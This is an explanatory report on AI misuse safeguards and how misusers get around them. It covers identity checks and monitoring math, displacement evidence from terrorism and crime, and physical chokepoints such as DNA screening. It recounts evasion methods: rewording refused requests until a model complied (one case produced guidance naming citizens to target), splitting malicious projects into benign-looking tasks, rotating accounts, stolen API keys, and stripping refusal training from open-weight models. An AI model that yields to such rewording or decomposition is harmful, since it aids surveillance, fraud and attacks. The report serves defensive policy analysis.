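Banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another in a minute. Identity checks make this harder. Anti-money-laundering laws already require banks to verify their customers, and Brown and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use similar checks to establish who is behind an account. Someone who keeps creating accounts then has to find new documents or payment methods, and the new accounts may form a pattern the company can detect.

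Identity checks can also supply some of the context missing from a request. If a company confirms that a user works for a security firm, it can let that user write exploits while still blocking everyone else. Verified access could restore much of what defenders lose under the four categories, and Anthropic says it wants such controls in place before it unblocks high-risk work on Fable 5.

Confirming where someone works does not confirm that they have permission for a particular job. A penetration tester may have a contract to attack one company's network but not its competitor's. These checks might have made GTG-1002's cover story harder to maintain, because the operators would have needed stolen or forged identities. A state-sponsored group could probably obtain these, so the checks are likely to work better against people with fewer resources.

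### Do these measures reduce the need for robust models?

Safety researchers have disagreed since the GPT-4 era about what safeguards can do in these cases. Some argue that a developer can prevent catastrophic misuse of a hosted model without making it much harder to jailbreak. For biological weapons, they propose removing dangerous biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to users who have proved their identity. Several different monitors would score each exchange, and experts would read perhaps the most suspicious 1%. If the experts found attempted misuse, the company would ban the user and inform the police.

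The argument depends on a misuser needing many requests and having no chance to practise. Suppose a weapons project takes 100 requests and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of catching the misuser before the end is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A 5% detection rate may be enough for a monitor that has to identify a misuser, though it would be far too low for a filter that has to block every harmful answer. The misuser gets no warning before the ban, so they cannot keep rewording a request until it works, as testers usually can.

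Other researchers support these measures but argue that the measures still require robust AI. The monitors are classifiers, and attackers may be able to fool them just as jailbreaks fool the main model. Having people read everything would avoid this problem but cost too much. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages, and a reviewer earning $10 an hour spends 15 seconds on each. Reading them all costs $12.50. If software can safely discard 99% of the messages, the cost falls to about 13 cents, but only a robust monitor can reliably keep the harmful ones for review.

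Both sides accept that more robust models and monitors would help, but they disagree about whether the robustness available at the time was already enough. The 99.4% figure is persuasive only if detection is roughly independent from one request to the next. If half of all misusers can disguise their requests in a way the monitors never detect, such as with a universal jailbreak that also works on the monitors, at least half of all misusers will complete their task, however many requests they send.

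The number of attempts also matters. If 200 people independently tried such a project, each with a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one would finish would be about 70%. Defenders of the plan would respond to a series of serious cases by spending more on human review or shutting the service down.

False alarms also become more likely as a user sends more requests. If 0.1% of harmless requests trigger a false alarm, a biologist who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. This is a strong reason for a person to review the evidence before the company bans anyone.

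Cybercrime calls for a different balance of safeguards. Its damage usually builds up over many requests by many people, so a developer may be able to miss some harmful requests without a catastrophe. But removing the dangerous knowledge is impractical, since a model that can write good software also contains a great deal of knowledge about how to break it. Requiring everyone who writes software with the model to prove their identity would affect a large share of its customers.

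Evidence since then supports both sides. Anthropic's detection of GTG-1002 shows that a company can catch misusers who have already deceived its model, but the intrusions show the harm they can do before they are caught. UK AISI's testers were exempt from OpenAI's bans, so a better test would give a skilled team ordinary accounts, enforce bans without warning and measure how much of a harmful project the team could finish. The case for relying on monitoring is reasonably strong for long projects on hosted models, but much weaker when a misuser needs only one answer.

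### Privacy, exclusion and many accounts

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A monitor that checks a user's whole history reveals more than one that checks a single message, and a false alarm can lead an employee to read private questions about health or legal trouble. Pramod and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of decomposed tasks in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A company looking for persistent misusers might want to know about those attempts, but sending them all to human reviewers would expose many conversations in which the agent had already prevented the harm.

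Identity checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong but lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Verified access for defenders will probably favour large companies, because students and freelance researchers have more trouble proving a professional need. Checks also make it easier to exclude people for who they are. With reliable checks, Anthropic could have obeyed the US order of June 2026 by keeping Fable 5 available to Americans and cutting off everyone else.

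These drawbacks affect all users, but a determined attacker may avoid much of the monitoring. Brown and colleagues assume the company can connect a user's requests across sessions, but acknowledge that someone could prevent this by switching between accounts. Kothamasu and colleagues add that an attacker might use different models for different parts of a task. Each company would then see only a few harmless requests from an apparently ordinary customer.

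## Where do misusers go when one route is closed?

When a company refuses a request or closes an account, the misuser can reword the request, open another account, use another model or give up. If most misusers give up, even a patch that is easy to bypass prevents a good deal of harm. If most switch, the patch may only move the harm elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. Researchers have measured displacement in terrorism and ordinary crime for decades, and their evidence is much better than the evidence on AI misuse.

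### Hijackers and metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes later found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, but that drop cannot show whether would-be hijackers turned to other kinds of attack.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such a switch in quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent counts of all types, so it can detect whether kidnappings tend to rise after hijackings fall. They used it to test six policies.

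Metal detectors reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. The Reagan administration's tougher policy on terrorism, which included two laws in 1984 and a raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports that Sandler concluded that attackers who targeted people instead of protected buildings may have caused fewer incidents but greater harm to people.

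The exact rate of substitution is uncertain because wars and politics also affect the number of attacks. A systematic review published by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. It reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but describes the shift to other attacks only as a possibility.

The harm done by the replacement matters as much as the number of people who switch. Suppose that each attack a measure prevents leads to d replacement attacks, each h times as harmful as the original. The measure then prevents only a share

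1 − dh

of the harm it seems to prevent. If attackers replace half of the prevented attacks with equally harmful ones, half of the benefit remains. If the replacements are twice as harmful, none of it does.

### Burglars often give up

Ordinary crime moves much less than the terrorism results might suggest. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder through measures such as better locks and lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had changed outside the measure's target. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of these observations, and in 27% it fell outside the target too, an effect called "diffusion of benefit". When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the reduction at the target.

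The 26% is a share of observations, so it does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. Two reviewers independently judged whether each result was consistent with displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the figures only as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss kinds of displacement they did not look for.

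Crime fell under the New Deal for Communities, a programme to improve deprived neighbourhoods in England. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* found virtually no displacement of crime to the surrounding areas, and fairly widespread benefits there.

Many crimes depend on a convenient opportunity. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a brochure from the European Union Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), gives the example of an industrial area that is deserted after closing time. If the owners put up fences and lights, many of the offenders are likely to give up rather than look for another target.

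A terrorist group is different because many kinds of attack can serve its aim. Some misusers of AI probably resemble the burglars, such as someone who asks a chatbot for a forged letter on impulse and drops the idea when it refuses. But a spy agency has a task to finish and will look for another way. Switching is also easier with AI, since a burglar has to find and study a new building while a chatbot user can open another website in seconds. The crime figures therefore probably understate how much AI misuse shifts to other routes.

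### What misusers did after a refusal

AI companies have published accounts of what particular misusers did when one route was closed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reports like this omit anyone who evaded detection, and they are unlikely to include people who gave up after one refusal. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases. The reports can therefore show which responses happen, but not how common each one is.

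Users often got past a refusal by rewording the request. In one case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese police and security operation against dissent. The user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". In another, Claude refused some of the work on a Turkish company's system for manipulating Malaysian elections, and the user negotiated milder wording and continued.

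A refusal can still reduce harm when the misuser settles for something less dangerous. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to falsely name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user turned to claims from anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but without false accusations from Claude against named people, so h in the formula above was probably below 1.

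Other misusers split the work into smaller requests. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Anthropic admits its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the project into small web-development tasks over several sessions. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who did much the same with ChatGPT. The model refused their direct requests for malicious code, so they asked for components with legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere.

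This kind of displacement still takes skill. Many of the criminals' requests required deep knowledge of Windows, and a beginner might not have known which components to ask for. OpenAI found no evidence that the group had gained any ability it could not have got from public sources. That limits both how much harm the model added and how much a better safeguard could have prevented.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar cases involving two Chinese hacking groups. APT31 invented a story about security research to get help planning attacks on American targets. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to research and debug its tools. Gemini did not comply when UNC795 tried to create prohibited capabilities, but the group evidently found the permitted help useful enough to return.

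### New accounts and stolen ones

A banned misuser has to find another way in, and some prepare one beforehand. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while generating at least 1,500 fake news headlines and 300 false stories. After banning the accounts, Anthropic expected the operation to return, so it built detectors for the operation's behaviour. Unlike a list of banned accounts, these detectors can recognise the same person under a new name.

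Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* reports that the Russian-speaking group behind another malware campaign used temporary email addresses to open ChatGPT accounts. The group used each account for a single session, to make one small improvement to its code, so banning any one account would have done little to slow it.

Some misusers steal access instead. Companies that build products on Claude use an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer for billing. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. His software switched between keys and mixed his requests with those of the real owners. Identity checks do little to stop this, because the misuser is using the account of someone who has already passed them.

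Stolen access can also be cheap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that a Russian-speaking criminal paid a reseller $4 for a grey-market key. But one group that Anthropic investigated cheated the people who bought its discounted access to Claude, secretly sending their requests to a different model and stealing their passwords.

Companies that share information can track people who move between services. OpenAI warned Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to an operation on Claude that was producing political posts in batches of 50.

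### Boko Haram's use of several models

Organised groups can spread their use over many services from the start. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 57 sessions. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that both of the group's factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for purposes that included planning attacks and designing explosives. Interviewees described jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts.

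Misusers also teach each other these methods. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the Islamic State has reportedly offered training in jailbreaking since 2023 and has taught Boko Haram commanders. DW reports that other extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A patch that would stop a beginner working alone may be much less effective against one who can get help from a specialist in their group.

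These accounts come from former members and do not show how much the answers improved any attack. According to ADF Magazine, Juelich writes only that users got past "some safeguards". But these users try several services, and they would keep doing so even if one of them improved. Juelich wants companies to test their systems against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back", according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

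### Models that no ban can reach

A few of the misusers in Anthropic's report already had their own models or tools. A Chinese researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. A consultant used Claude to write a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the surveillance.

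Someone blocked by every hosted service can turn to an open-weight model. When a developer patches a hosted model on its own servers, every user gets the change at once. An open-weight model runs on the user's computer or a server the user rents, so people who have the old version can keep it even if the developer publishes a safer one. They can also run it without any classifier or monitoring, and they have no account for the developer to ban.

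The remaining protection is the model's training to refuse, which users can remove. The Indian Express reports that recent tools have made this easy even for people with little expertise.

Davies says UK AISI's testers have seen much less progress in safeguards for models whose parameters an attacker can alter than for hosted models. A summary published with his talk says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise. If that refers to time, a job that takes seven hours on a hosted model would take 28 minutes on an open-weight one. Davies does not give the figure in the talk, and a single ratio cannot describe every pair of models, so we can be confident only that open-weight models are easier to compromise, not by how much.

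Even so, many criminals prefer hosted models. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, examined more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground forums and found that over 77% were about avoiding the restrictions on public models. That share exaggerates the preference, because users of unrestricted models have no restrictions to discuss. But ReliaQuest, another security company, also finds that criminals favour the leading models when they want better output or deep research.

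Some products sold to criminals as independent models rely on jailbroken commercial ones, as Google Threat Intelligence Group found with Xanthorox. Patching the commercial models could therefore disrupt a service whose users think they no longer depend on them.

### How much can a patch cost a misuser?

A misuser who has an alternative will switch to it if the current route becomes too much trouble. Suppose a project takes 10 hours with a hosted model, 14 hours with an open-weight model and 40 hours without AI. The table shows how long the project takes if the misuser always chooses the fastest route.

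| Hours that patches add to the hosted route | Total if the open-weight model is available | Total if no open-weight model can help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 50 | 14 | 40 |

With the open-weight model available, even perfect patches can add no more than four hours to the misuser's work. Without it, patches can add as many as 30 hours and remove all the uplift. Patching a hosted model can therefore hinder a well-informed misuser only to the extent that the model is ahead of the best alternative. Anthropic made a similar point when it argued that other models could produce the outputs that led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

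Real misusers are not always so well informed. Some don't know which open-weight model to choose, and the largest models need expensive hardware. For these people, a patch can add more than four hours to the project or end it. Patching therefore helps most against casual misuse and least against groups with specialists.

### The capability lag

The hosted model's lead is temporary, because open-weight developers catch up. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, so the gap may have changed since.

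Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January and open-weight models match it six months later. Even a perfect safeguard on the hosted model keeps the ability from misusers only until 1 July. If someone finds a jailbreak on the first day and the developer takes a month to patch it, the patch keeps the ability from misusers for five months. That falls to two months if open-weight models catch up in three.

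Hosted models keep gaining abilities that open-weight models do not yet have. Good safeguards on hosted models can therefore keep misusers behind the frontier by about the time open-weight models take to catch up, for as long as that gap lasts. Misusers' abilities still grow, but defenders get to use each new one first. This is valuable if defenders use the time to do things like find and fix software flaws before attackers have models that can find them too.

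Criminals evidently want the newest models. A Russian-speaking group that had previously robbed hotel booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. It stole other companies' API keys, but restricted access kept it from using the most advanced model.

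How far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones also varies widely around the average, depending on the task. An open-weight model can match a hosted one on a benchmark and still fail at a long, complicated attack. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attackers cannot simply ask open-weight models to run fully automated hacking campaigns, but the models do speed up experts' work. An open-weight model may therefore already be good enough for an expert who needs help with one step, while a beginner who needs the model to do everything still has to wait.

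### Filtering what a model learns

The developer of an open-weight model can build in some protection before releasing it, for example by filtering detailed information about biological weapons out of the training data. Unlike refusal training, which hides what a model knows, filtering is meant to keep the model from learning the material, so that there is less dangerous knowledge for a user to uncover.

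*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filter first searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then passed them to a classifier that judged whether to remove them. This kept many harmless documents that happened to contain a suspicious term, and it added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

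The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. As a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker might, by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier protections added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

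An attacker can avoid retraining a filtered model by giving it the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous material placed in front of them, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore protects least against a misuser who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them. The experiment used small models and tested them with multiple-choice questions instead of real weapons work, so it cannot show how much filtering a frontier model's training data would slow a real project.

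Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later found that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Even their largest models were far smaller than commercial ones, but the trend is encouraging because filtering would be of little use if it worked only on small models.

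Filtering training data is impractical for hacking knowledge, and it has to happen before release because a developer cannot filter a model that people have already downloaded. If one company filters its data and another releases an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data, misusers can download the second model.

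## How does AI misuse differ from threats that need physical supplies?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely and give copies to other people. A bomb maker uses up explosive with every bomb and has to get more, which gives shops, customs officers and the police another chance to notice.

A chokepoint is a step that many attackers must pass and that defenders can control. Even if safeguards cannot stop a determined misuser from getting answers from a model, a later chokepoint may still prevent the harm.

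### What makes a supply easy to guard

A scarce material is easier to control because there are few sellers to watch, and if inspectors can count it, they can tell when some is missing. Transporting it leaves delivery records and exposes it to searches. If each use consumes the material, an attacker has to come back for more. Control is harder when something also has innocent uses, because every restriction affects honest buyers too. It is harder still when the thing can be copied, because one leak can then supply everyone.

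The time between attempts also matters. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) says gene-length DNA takes about a week to arrive. If each attempt to get past a control has an independent 1% chance of success, 52 attempts give a 41% chance of at least one success. Those attempts take a year for someone who waits a week for each result, but less than an hour for someone who sends a chatbot one prompt a minute.

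| | Fissile material | Explosives precursors | Parts for improvised bombs | Synthetic DNA | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it scarce? | Very | No | No | Partly, because specialist companies make most of it | No | No |
| Can authorities or suppliers count it? | Yes, by weight | Partly, from sales records | Hardly | Yes, by order | Yes, by request | No |
| Does someone have to transport it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
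| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a weapon | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Does it have innocent uses? | A few | Many | Many | Many | Many | Many |
| Can people copy it? | No | No | No | Yes, in a laboratory | No, but they can share accounts | Yes, perfectly |
| How soon can an attacker try again? | Months or years | Days | Hours or days | A day to a week | Seconds | Seconds |

### Fissile material and explosives precursors

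Fissile material is the strongest example of a supply chokepoint. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either in quantity takes large industrial plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check declared stocks against records, so they can detect a shortfall if material is stolen. Someone who steals an AI model by copying it leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed.

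A terrorist who gets perfect instructions for a nuclear weapon from an AI model still lacks the fissile material. Restricting that material works less well against governments, which can build their own plants to produce it, as North Korea did. It also protects only against nuclear weapons.

Explosives precursors are chemicals that people can use to make explosives, and many also have ordinary uses at home or at work. The European Union regulates them under Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since 1 February 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019). The law aims to limit what the public can obtain and to have suspicious transactions reported throughout the supply chain, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019).

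The limits resemble a classifier's safety margin, and the reports resemble account monitoring. The limits inconvenience some honest customers, although many can use a weaker product instead, much as Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. The reports add information about the buyer, since a shop assistant may notice that a customer can't explain why they want so much of something, even if each purchase is legal.

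The number of attacks such rules prevent is hard to measure. Honest customers can behave oddly, so a count of suspicious sales is weak evidence about bomb-making. A bomb maker may also switch to a chemical the rules do not cover, but finding, buying and testing it takes much longer than rewording a prompt.

### The $18 billion campaign against improvised bombs

In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military faced a physical threat that was more like AI misuse. Insurgents made improvised explosive devices (IEDs), often hidden along roads, from cheap parts with civilian uses. In *Ghosts of the Road* (War on the Rocks, 2025), US Navy officers Andrew Tenbusch and Trevor Phillips-Levine describe how the bomb makers adapted. Early bombs were simple and went off under pressure. Later ones had more sophisticated charges, and some had remote triggers. The military bought jammers, sensors and heavily armoured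 vehicles, but each time the insurgents changed tactics, seemingly overnight.

The American side was much slower, because most of its changes needed contracts, production lines and months of delivery. Suppose a countermeasure works for *a* days before attackers adapt, and defenders then need *c* days to introduce the next one. They have a working countermeasure for

a / (a + c)

of the time. If attackers adapt in a week and defenders take six months, the share is about 4%. If defenders take one day, it is 88%. AI developers have a real advantage here, since they can apply a patch to every user of a hosted model at once, while an army has to fit armour to one vehicle at a time. They lose much of that advantage if attackers need only hours to find another jailbreak. The formula also ignores any lasting benefit from old countermeasures, which still stop attackers who have not adapted.

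The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the campaign in *Warfighter Support* (2012). Congress had given the Joint IED Defeat Organization, the Pentagon body that led it, more than $18 billion through fiscal year 2011. A separate task force received over $40 billion between fiscal years 2005 and 2010 for vehicles to protect troops from mines and bombs.

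GAO found that the organisation could not reliably tell whether the spending worked. For example, it tracked the percentage of its projects that a military service adopted, which does not show how much they reduced the threat. It also dropped the performance measures in one plan after deciding that they had little to do with its goals. Six systems that used energy to neutralise bombs had cost about $104 million, and GAO thought they might duplicate one another because the services had not worked together. AI developers risk a similar mistake if they count the jailbreaks they patch but never measure how long it takes to find the next one.

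The campaign had other failures. The Center for Public Integrity's *JIEDDO the Manhattan Project that bombed* reports that officials ended some projects because they duplicated others, they did not work or the military did not want them. According to Federal News Network, a later review by the Pentagon's inspector general judged the general process for developing and delivering new equipment effective, although it found that 8.4% of projects between 2012 and 2015 had not undergone enough testing.

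The battlefield results are just as hard to interpret. In October 2009, GAO told Congress that insurgents had begun using fewer bombs in Iraq, but that incidents in Afghanistan had risen significantly. The bombs killed 368 coalition troops in Afghanistan in 2010, the highest annual total up to then, according to the Times Free Press article *Pentagon has little success fighting IEDs despite billions spent*. But the US was also moving forces from Iraq to Afghanistan, so the rise does not show that the countermeasures had stopped working.

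Tenbusch and Phillips-Levine say the measures saved lives, but they call the campaign a strategic defeat, mainly because of its cost. They put the ratio of defensive to offensive spending at 1,000 to 1. At that ratio, the US could not expect to win by making its opponents run out of money. The money may still have been well spent, because one armoured vehicle can protect its crew many times and lives are worth far more than bomb parts.

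The officers think better training may have done the most to reduce casualties. Troops learned to recognise signs of a bomb and expose themselves less. Training and armour protect the target, so they keep some of their value when the attacker changes the trigger. A jammer that blocks one kind of signal is more like a patch for one jailbreak.

Defenders still had ways to stop improvised bombs that they don't have against AI misuse, because each bomb needed parts, a maker and someone to put it in place. Arresting a skilled maker could reduce the supply of bombs, but a published jailbreak keeps working after the person who found it is caught.

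### Patching the software that checks DNA orders

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which use software to screen the orders against the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023, two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software no longer recognised them. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues helped update the software before publishing the finding in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

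Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that researchers generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. DNA screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many redesigned ones. *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned versions. After most of the software's makers issued updates, the tools flagged 72% on average.

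The comparison sets one weak tool beside a later average, so it overstates the improvement across all tools. The 72% probably makes the update look worse than it was, because it includes many redesigned proteins that are unlikely to work. The study's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives a final average of 97% for the designs most likely to keep their original function. This figure is more useful for safety, but it still depends on computer predictions because the researchers did not make any of the proteins.

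A 3% failure rate would matter a lot if attackers could keep trying unnoticed. If the misses are independent, someone who orders 20 different designs has a 46% chance of getting at least one through. But they also trigger about 19 alarms on average, and each order is tied to a customer and a delivery address. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), points out that companies can check both the order and the customer.

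The update took about two years and required a good deal of secrecy. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the researchers borrowed methods that software companies use for unknown security flaws. They worked with DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. When they discussed whom they could safely tell, they decided to include people who already had the tools and skill to reproduce the result within a few hours, since keeping it from them would achieve little. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would do something similar for jailbreaks.

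Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested four updated tools against a different tactic, in which a buyer splits a redesigned sequence into small pieces. Two worked without further changes. A third missed too many harmful sequences and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but other versions of both did better.

The update therefore also worked against a new tactic, whereas the changes to GPT-5.6 did not stop UK AISI's testers. But the DNA test was less demanding, because the researchers started mostly from designs that at least three of the four tools had already caught, and nobody redesigned them to beat the updated software. Several of the researchers also work for companies that make the software or sell DNA.

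A redesigned protein still has to work, so an attacker has less freedom than someone rewording a request. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 paper, argues that physical and chemical requirements greatly restrict which proteins can function. Someone using a chatbot can see at once whether a reworded request produced an answer, while someone redesigning a protein has to make and test it. Wittmann and colleagues cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that the AI design tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough to escape updated software while keeping the protein functional.

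That advantage could disappear as design tools improve. Wittmann and colleagues say current screening software would become ineffective if AI could design working proteins that barely resemble known ones. Software that predicts what a sequence does would be a broader defence, like a classifier built around a category of harm. No such software was ready for operational use in July 2026. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls it an open question whether screening can keep up.

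The more immediate weakness is that an attacker can avoid good screening software by ordering from a supplier that doesn't use it properly. Ticong notes that some DNA suppliers do not screen orders at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a red-team exercise in which most suppliers shipped a hazardous order to a fictitious customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the US government introduced voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal funding, but that a new executive order overrode that rule in mid-2025.

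### Servers and chips

General-purpose AI also has supply points, because every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer controls or rents. Withdrawing Fable 5 showed how strong this control can be, but it also stopped a great deal of legitimate work, which controls on fissile material rarely do.

Advanced chips are physical goods, and only a few companies can make them. Governments can count the chips, restrict their export and ask data centres who their customers are. These measures are much more useful for controlling who trains a powerful model than who uses one afterwards.

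By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND calculations, while generating T tokens takes about 2NT. The ratio between them is

6ND / 2NT = 3D / T.

A misuser needs far less computation than the model's developer did. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 45 million times as much computation as generating a million tokens with it. The misuser still needs hardware with enough memory to hold the model, but can rent it.

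Someone who automates misuse on a huge scale needs much more computing power. At a trillion generated tokens, the ratio falls to 45, and a cloud company might well notice the activity. Control over computing power could therefore limit mass automated attacks even after a developer releases a model's parameters, but it would do little to stop a person who wants help with one crime.

### What 153 novices achieved in a laboratory

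Biological misuse still requires physical work after the model has answered. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that someone has to turn a digital design into genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it, and that each step is an opportunity to reduce the risk.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of 153 participants with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without language models. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete the tasks.

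The researchers turned the models' safety classifiers off, so the trial measured what a beginner might gain if those classifiers failed. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly lowering the success rate, greatly raising it or having no effect.

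AI may have helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with AI also reached the step more often. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

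The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended unsuitable materials, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. Using the models more did not predict success. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and watching someone handle cells may teach more than a written explanation.

Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that laboratory work was difficult for beginners even with AI, but weak evidence about how much the AI helped.

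The trial probably makes a real project look easier than it is, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. But it may also understate the danger. The models date from mid-2025, a year before Fable 5, which worried Anthropic enough to restrict its answers on biology. The trial also tested beginners, whereas an experienced scientist can recognise bad advice. Automated laboratory equipment might reduce the need for some of the manual skills the beginners lacked.

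### What to guard for each kind of harm

Protecting fissile material should do more to prevent nuclear terrorism than improving a chatbot's refusals. Explosives are harder to control because people can replace one ingredient with another. Limits on ingredient sales are still useful, and they work better when models refuse to help people find substitutes.

Biological weapons need strong protection both at the model and at the supply of physical materials. DNA suppliers can question an order whichever model the buyer used, and a beginner may fail in the laboratory. But a laboratory can copy DNA after obtaining it, and a dangerous pathogen can spread by itself, so a single failure of these protections could be catastrophic. This risk justifies a wide safety margin on hosted models. It also makes mandatory DNA screening attractive, because screening would still work against someone with a downloaded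 model.

Most cybercrime has no physical stage like this. An attacker with a computer and an internet connection can use a model's answer straight away and test the result against the target. Safeguards on hosted models can delay access to new abilities, but organisations also have to fix their software and limit how far an intruder can get. Like armour and training against roadside bombs, those two steps help protect them whichever model the attacker used.

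Fraud often has a later, non-physical chokepoint because the criminal has to receive the money. A bank can delay an unusual transfer or ask the customer to confirm it, which catches some frauds, whether written by AI or by hand. These checks do not help if the victim pays in a way that no company can reverse.

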